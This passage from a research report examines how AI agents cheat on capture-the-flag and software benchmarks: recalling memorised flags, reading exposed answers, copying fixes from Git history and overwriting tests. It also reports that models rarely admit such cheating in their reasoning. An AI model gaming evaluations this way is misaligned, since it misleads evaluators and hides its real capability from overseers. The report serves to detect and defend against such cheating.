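AISI's tasks include explicit rules, so its rates should be lower than Dreadnode's rates without a rule, and they are for all three models. Each Dreadnode rate comes from only 23 runs, so one run changes it by 4.3 percentage points and a small difference between rates is weak evidence. The two audits also define cheating differently, since AISI includes attacks on any system outside the task's scope. Still, GPT-5.4's rate in Dreadnode's audit ranges from 8.7% to 56.5% when only the prompt changes, so a cheating rate applies only to a model under particular instructions.

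### Flags that leave no action to find

All four audits search mainly for actions, such as opening a web page or reading a file, so they can miss recalled flags. Dreadnode's two categories don't cover recall. In Run C of the bakery task, the agent wrote the flag from memory, and Dreadnode's pipeline would probably label that run as solved.

Dreadnode calls the share of clean passes the "solve rate" and treats it as a measure of genuine capability. This measure is weaker than a verified solve rate, because a pass counts as clean if nobody finds a sign of cheating, and nobody checks that the agent carried out an exploit. The CTF-ABACUS study did check, and Milner and colleagues found that verified exploits account for only 62–87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Dreadnode's tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, so the models could have trained on write-ups of them.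 Rules against searching would not stop a model from remembering those write-ups, and might make it rely on them more.

Mohl and colleagues counted apparent memorisation as a form of access to the answer but found it hard to grade. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a program's default secret key was already known and used it to forge a login cookie. The key had not appeared in the prompt or any tool output. Both reviewers and the human grader scored this as a "potential" violation, below the level that counts as a detection. This score is reasonable because a real attacker could also know the default key of a public program.

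In *Shortcutting the Fix*, a September 2026 audit of software benchmarks, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in which agents repair real projects. They count memory as a separate type of shortcut, labelled "MEMORY", which covers writing code or taking other actions based on a solution reconstructed from training. Three judge models vote on whether each run contains a shortcut and whether it helped.

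The researchers removed later changes from the projects' Git histories and ran the tasks with and without network access. With the network off, agents could not download a solution, so memory is the most likely source of the successful shortcuts. The researchers also tested a rule telling agents to build their own solution without using downloaded or memorised code. The table shows the results with the network off.

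| Model | Successful shortcuts, no rule | Successful shortcuts, with rule | Pass@1, no rule | Pass@1, with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.2% | 6.1% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.9% | 4.3% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 34.0% | 8.7% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Detected shortcuts fell by roughly three-quarters or more, but scores hardly changed. The models may have solved the tasks without relying on memory, or the rule may have led them to stop mentioning remembered code while still using it. The judges can't tell which happened, because a remembered repair and a new one can be identical.

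The judges may also be unreliable. The panel consisted of the same three models whose runs it judged, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own output. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes, but they checked only Qwen's runs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the judges found no successful shortcuts by GLM or Qwen with the network off and no rule in the prompt, as expected if there was no earlier solution to remember. But under the same conditions they recorded successful shortcuts in 24.0% of DeepSeek's runs, a rate that is hard to explain by memory of the solutions and may include mistakes by the judges.

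This category would be easier to apply to CTF tasks in one respect, because an agent wouldn't invent a long random flag by chance, whereas two programmers can write the same repair independently. The judges would still have to rule out that the agent derived the flag, and they couldn't detect recall that the agent never wrote down.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

If a model recalls something without visibly acting on it, its writing is the best remaining evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives special weight to written reasoning, on the grounds that it often reveals intent before any action does. AISI's results suggest that evaluators can't depend on written reasoning to reveal intent.

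AISI first asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge the action, they often said it was permitted, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

Their reasoning was often uninformative as well. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning before each action, produced none before the cheating actions in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out its reasoning, but in 40% of cases that reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning, a problem that many outside evaluators will share.

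If an agent writes that it remembers the bakery flag from a contest, a reviewer has good reason to investigate. But the absence of such an admission is weak evidence that the agent solved the task honestly. AISI could detect cheating that agents didn't admit because the prohibited action remained in the trace, whereas unadmitted recall may leave only a correct flag with no visible source.

### Do developers audit their cyber scores?

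Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the system cards or technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, evaluate cyber capabilities, but none of them reported checking those results for cheating. They may have made checks that they didn't publish, so the review is stronger evidence that checks weren't reported than that they weren't made.

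Anthropic could already make such checks. In February 2026, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detection system found three more cases of cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the later card for Claude Opus 4.7 excluded cheated runs from its software scores but did not mention a similar correction to its cybersecurity scores.

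Their review predates the cards for the models released in September 2026, so it can't show what developers do now. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. Changing that risk rating doesn't correct a benchmark score for runs in which a model cheated.

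## Designing tasks that resist exposed and memorised flags

Audits can discount a flag obtained without the exploit, but only after the run, and they miss some cases. A benchmark's builder can also design the task so that a model that skips the exploit ends up with a wrong flag or none. No single design blocks every shortcut, and some of the most effective designs make a benchmark harder to share or less like real security work.

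### A new flag for every run

A randomised flag is one that the harness generates anew for each run, so copies in write-ups or training data no longer match. Suppose players have published the bakery task's original flag, `demo{stale_but_valid}`. The builder changes the harness so that each time the website starts, the staff page gets a flag with 12 random hexadecimal characters. Four runs might go like this:

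| What the agent does | Flag submitted | Result | How it got the flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submits a flag at once | `demo{stale_but_valid}` | Wrong | Recall |
| Downloads a write-up and copies its flag | `demo{stale_but_valid}` | Wrong | External lookup |
| Remembers the write-up's method, sets `role=staff` and opens `/staff` | `demo{c41e07b92fa6}` | Correct | A real exploit, with a remembered method |
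| Prints its environment variables and finds the flag | `demo{0b7de85c1934}` | Correct | Direct exposure |

The first two agents would have passed the old task but fail the new one. Nothing on the running website could have led them to the old flag, so submitting it is evidence that they recalled it or looked it up. A reviewer can usually tell which from the trace, but should also check the agent's container for an old copy of the staff page. To use this evidence, the harness has to keep a list of retired flags and compare wrong submissions with it.

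Rotation doesn't affect the third agent because the server gives the current flag to anyone with the right cookie. Rotation also can't fix the packaging mistake in the fourth run. The builder passed the new flag to the website in an environment variable and gave the agent's container the same settings, so every run exposes a fresh flag.

Contest organisers have used the same idea to catch human players copying from each other. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2014 picoCTF contest, in which 3,185 eligible teams of school students competed for 12 days. On some tasks, the organisers gave different teams different flags. A team that submitted a flag that was correct only for another version of the task had probably copied it. Such flags made up about 0.8% of submissions to these tasks, but 14% of teams submitted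 at least one.

In 68% of these cases, the team later solved the task itself. An agent that submits a retired flag may also be able to carry out the exploit, so a harness should record the submission, let the agent continue, and record whether it solves the task.

Burket and colleagues note that this detects copying only if players don't know that the flags differ. A model that has read about a benchmark's rotating flags might not submit one it has memorised. The evaluator would then lose this evidence of copying, but the model would gain nothing from the memorised flag.

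The picoCTF organisers could also trace leaks. When players posted flags on message boards and video streams during the contest, the flags usually showed which team had leaked them. A benchmark builder could give each laboratory its own set of flags. If a model later recited one, the builder could tell whose copy of the benchmark, or whose published traces, had probably reached the training data.

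The picoCTF organisers first planned to create each team's version on demand, but this was too slow with many players, so they prepared a fixed pool. A benchmark should avoid publishing such a pool because a model could memorise all the flags in it. Most picoCTF flags came from a hash of the version number and a secret key for the task, so the program that created the task and the one that checked answers could both calculate the flag without storing it. A benchmark could replace the version number with a random number for each run, as long as it keeps the key out of its public code.

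### Flags built into a program or ciphertext

Changing the bakery flag means editing one line of a web page. In a reverse-engineering task, the flag may be part of the program, and in a cryptography task it may be part of the encrypted message, so the builder has to recompile the program or encrypt the message again. This requires the author's source code or encryption script, which may no longer exist for an old contest. A new flag can also change the puzzle. If a program checks a password with a set of equations, a different password needs different equations, which may be easier or harder to solve.

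One picoCTF task used a Caesar cipher. For each version, the server created a flag, added it to a fixed message, chose a random shift and encrypted the result. This was easy to automate because the organisers knew every step in creating the task.

Another picoCTF task shows how randomisation can expose a flag. Players had to decrypt a message that the server had encrypted by XOR with a one-byte key. The organisers generated 100 versions, choosing each key at random from 256 possible values. One version got the key 0, and XOR with 0 changes nothing, so its flag was in plain text. With 100 random keys, the chance that at least one would be 0 was about one in three. On most versions, players submitted about ten wrong answers for every correct one, but on this version correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one.

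In a third task, an error in the answer checker cut off a final "t" or "d", which affected about one version in thirteen. The organisers had solved several versions of each task before the contest without noticing the error. A benchmark that rotates its flags should therefore run its reference solution on every version. This would catch the faulty checker but not the key of 0, because the reference solution works on that version too. The builder also has to search the files the agent receives for exposed flags.

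Some tasks can keep the flag outside the program. The security company blog post *The Motivation And Design Behind Autogenerated Challenges*, from ForAllSecure, describes a picoCTF template that compiles a vulnerable program and puts the flag in a separate protected file. The program runs with extra permissions, so a player who takes control of it can read the file. The builder can change the flag without recompiling the program. This doesn't work when the flag is the password the player has to figure out.

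If a flag has to stay fixed, the builder can store only its hash, as the archive behind CTF-Dojo does for many tasks. This protects a long random flag, but an agent with the hash could find a four-digit flag by hashing all 10,000 possibilities locally, without using any submissions. Mistakes in hashed flags are also hard to spot by eye. Zhuo and colleagues warn that the archive's maintainers captured and encoded these flags by hand, and report four bugs.

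A builder can also check for the attack's effect instead of using a flag, as CVE-Bench does. The agent then has no string to recall or copy, but it may be able to cause the effect without the intended attack. Hamin and Edelman report that the agent passed by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, for example by crashing the server with a generic attack.

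### Changing the task as well as the flag

The builder has to change the task itself to make a remembered method less useful. When Zhuo and colleagues collected training runs, they varied port numbers, file paths, timestamps and installed packages, and added code that did nothing. On the bakery site, the builder could similarly rename the cookie from `role` to `tier` and move the staff page to a new address. A memorised command would then fail, but an agent that remembered the site trusts its cookies would still have an advantage.

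The Evolve-CTF tool changes a task's code more thoroughly but preserves what the program does, so builders who use it should change the flag separately. Its automatic check that a task is still solvable limits which tasks it can use. Honarvar and colleagues found 19 Python tasks in InterCode-CTF that strong models could solve, but dropped five because their files contained deliberate syntax errors or their reference solutions were faulty or missing.

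Deeper changes to the puzzle make it difficult to keep the versions equally hard. Burket and colleagues had prototypes that generated substantially different puzzles, such as programs with new constraints on their input, but left them out of the 2014 contest for this reason. They expect the approach to work best for beginners' tasks, where the player already knows which attack to use and has to carry it out. In a good advanced task, most of the work is often finding an unusual weakness or combination of weaknesses. If a model has memorised what to look for, new names and addresses won't restore the original difficulty, so altered versions are least effective on the tasks that best test discovery.

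### Keeping the answer out of the agent's reach

Direct exposure requires a different defence, because even a new flag can leak. The harness should create the flag when the run starts and give it only to the target. The agent sends its answer to a checker in a separate environment, which returns only whether the answer is correct. The agent can then get the flag without the exploit only if the target itself reveals it.

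A clean task image contains only the files that the agent is supposed to have. Copying files from an approved list is safer than copying the task author's whole folder and deleting the solution, because it also leaves out forgotten notes and Git history. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the projects' Git histories.

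Each attempt also needs a fresh environment. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, which left correct answers in their memory, where the agent's program could read them. Answers need to be removed from the agent's environment, because locking them there is not safe. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file. An agent without the password could still list the file's contents and get a perfect score by replacing the tests with one that always passed.

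Randomised flags make it easier to check that an image contains no exposed flags. The builder starts the task, notes the new flag and searches for it in everything the agent can read, including environment variables and the prompt. The search should also cover common encodings, though it could still miss a copy inside a compressed file. In forensics tasks and others that give the agent an encoded flag, a human has to decide which copies belong to the puzzle.

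A decoy flag is a false flag in a place that an honest solution has no reason to use. The bakery's builder could leave `demo{77aa03d9e5b1}` in `old/staff.html` in the agent's container. An agent that submits it probably searched its own files instead of attacking the site. Putting a different decoy in each place would show where the agent looked. Cybench's dummy flags can also help show where a submitted flag came from, because an agent that submits one has used the local copy of the server.

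Decoys don't remove real leaks, and an agent that finds the true flag first will still pass. They can also penalise an honest agent that finds the decoy while exploring and uses one of its few submissions on it. The builder should therefore treat a decoy submission as a reason to read the trace, not as proof of cheating. Some contest tasks already contain fake flags as part of the puzzle, which makes an additional decoy harder to interpret.

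### Network isolation and its costs

An agent that can reach only the target cannot look up the flag or the solution. Agents often need the network to install tools, so the builder has to provide these in advance, for instance in a local copy of a package library. That copy must exclude the benchmark's own package, since NYU CTF Bench's package contained every flag.

Isolation also has to cover connections between containers. One goal in CVE-Bench was to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents passed this test so consistently, and found that the agents could contact the server directly because it was on the same network. Success rates fell by 10% after the fix.

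The main drawback of network isolation is that it makes the benchmark less realistic, because it also removes the documentation and databases that real attackers use. Evaluators who want to keep these resources can allow network access and audit the traces, or run the benchmark with and without access and report both scores. The difference between the two scores would include the benefit of legitimate research as well as copied solutions. Isolation also doesn't prevent a model from reproducing flags it has memorised.

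Isolation makes results easier to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, so the benchmark underestimated one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released.

### Private tasks and live contests

A new, unpublished task protects against a model recalling or looking up the flag or the solution method. Withholding an old contest task can't provide the same protection. Even a new task may not stay private for long if evaluators test commercial models through the developers' servers, because every run sends the prompts and files through them.

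Outsiders can't repeat a private test or look for mistakes in it, and a private task can still have a readable flag in the wrong folder. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues rewards builders both for publishing their data and for preventing contamination, although these goals conflict. SWE-Lancer and the database benchmark BIRD do both by publishing some tasks and keeping a private test set. If the two parts are equally difficult and a model does much better on the public one, memorisation is one possible reason.

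Live contests, like the five that Lee and colleagues entered, provide new tasks without the builder having to write them. A model can still look up answers if other players leak them during the contest, as they did in picoCTF 2014. The results are also hard to repeat, because a model released a year later can't enter the same contest and may have been trained on solutions to the archived tasks.

### Filtering the training data

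Model developers can remove benchmark material before training. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) did this for a family of security models adapted from Qwen models. They removed source records that appeared in the evaluation benchmarks, such as entries for particular vulnerabilities. They then used a language model to turn the remaining sources into training text and checked the results for overlap.

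The overlap check deleted any training sample that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's questions, answers or instructions, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It compared the samples against about 467,000 distinct sequences from the benchmarks. Together, the filters removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering can miss paraphrased material.

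Their benchmarks are mainly questions and classification tasks, and the same filter would work poorly on flags. Without punctuation, `demo{stale_but_valid}` is at most four words, so a write-up in a player's own words could contain the whole flag without matching any 13-word sequence. A developer would have to search for the flag itself and for encoded copies of it. A benchmark builder could make that possible without publishing the answers by supplying hashes of its long random flags. The developer would then hash every string in the flag format and delete the matches.

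Removing flags from the training data leaves the solution methods in it. To remove those too, a developer would have to exclude every write-up of the benchmark's tasks, including those with no flag. Filtering also can't undo earlier training. The MiST models started from pre-trained Qwen models, so they could have inherited memorised benchmark material however clean the new data was. Unless the data is public, an outside evaluator has to rely on the developer's account of all this.

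### Rules for the agent

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the prompt. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules and, for each benchmark, a standard specifying what agents may use, so that different evaluators' results are comparable. Dreadnode's stricter prompts greatly reduced searches for solutions, but a rule against using memory is hard to enforce. Rules are most useful for defining what a reviewer should count as cheating.

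### Checks before release

Builders can look for these faults before anyone reports a score. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers whether the harness clears old data, isolates the agent from the answers and keeps the setup fixed. It also calls for an automatic solution to show that each task is solvable, and a review of odd results in trial runs. For example, if agents fail easy tasks but pass hard ones, the hard ones may contain a shortcut.

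The checklist led to large corrections on CVE-Bench. One type of attack runs a `SLEEP` command to make a database pause. The scoring system only checked whether the word `SLEEP` appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass without the command running. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

They also applied the checklist to Cybench, which failed the criteria on preventing contamination and on plans to update the tasks, but met all ten criteria for task validity, including isolation from the answers. Later audits still found exposed Cybench flags, including the one on `robust_cbc`. Cybench had passed on isolation because the agent couldn't directly access the container with the answer, but that doesn't rule out a second copy in the agent's own container. Repackaging a benchmark for another harness can also introduce leaks, so each evaluator needs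 to check the version it runs.

Wang and colleagues automated this kind of check with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. It maps how the scoring works, scans for eight kinds of flaw and builds an exploit that scores as highly as possible without solving the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. Two of the eight kinds also occur in CTF tasks: answers the agent can reach in a file or at a public address, and unnecessary permissions such as unrestricted internet access.

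BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. None of the ten is a dedicated security benchmark, so these figures are weak evidence of how many CTF tasks have readable flags. A second coding agent then patched each benchmark, which stopped almost all of the original exploits. When BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had design faults that a patch could not fix, such as running the agent and the scoring system in the same process.

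On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the exploitable share to below 10%, and on two of them to zero. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit on those two, but a stronger agent might. These results give CTF builders a reason to separate the agent from the flag at the start instead of removing leaked copies one at a time.

A simple way to test a CTF benchmark would be to run a scripted agent that never contacts the target. It would search its prompt, files and environment for anything in the flag's format and submit what it found. On most web tasks, any success would mean the flag had leaked. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of such trivial agents, and note that Cybench's report did not include any.

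The table shows how each defence affects the ways of getting a flag or solution. "Closed" assumes that the builder applies the defence correctly.

| Defence | Recalled flag | Remembered method | Guessed flag | Exposed flag | External lookup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New random flag for each run | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed for old copies only | Closed for the flag, open for the method |
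| No flag, with a check of the attack's effect | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed for the flag, open for the method |
| Altered task with the same flag | Open | Reduced | Open | Open | Reduced for the method only |
| Flag kept only on the target | Open | Open | Open | Reduced | Open |
| Clean task image | Open | Open | Open | Reduced | Open |
| Decoy flags | Open | Open | Open | Sometimes detected | Open |
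| Network isolation | Open | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| New private tasks | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Closed |
| Live contests | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Filtered training data | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Open |
| Rules in the prompt | Cannot be verified | Cannot be verified | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Checks before release | Open | Open | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
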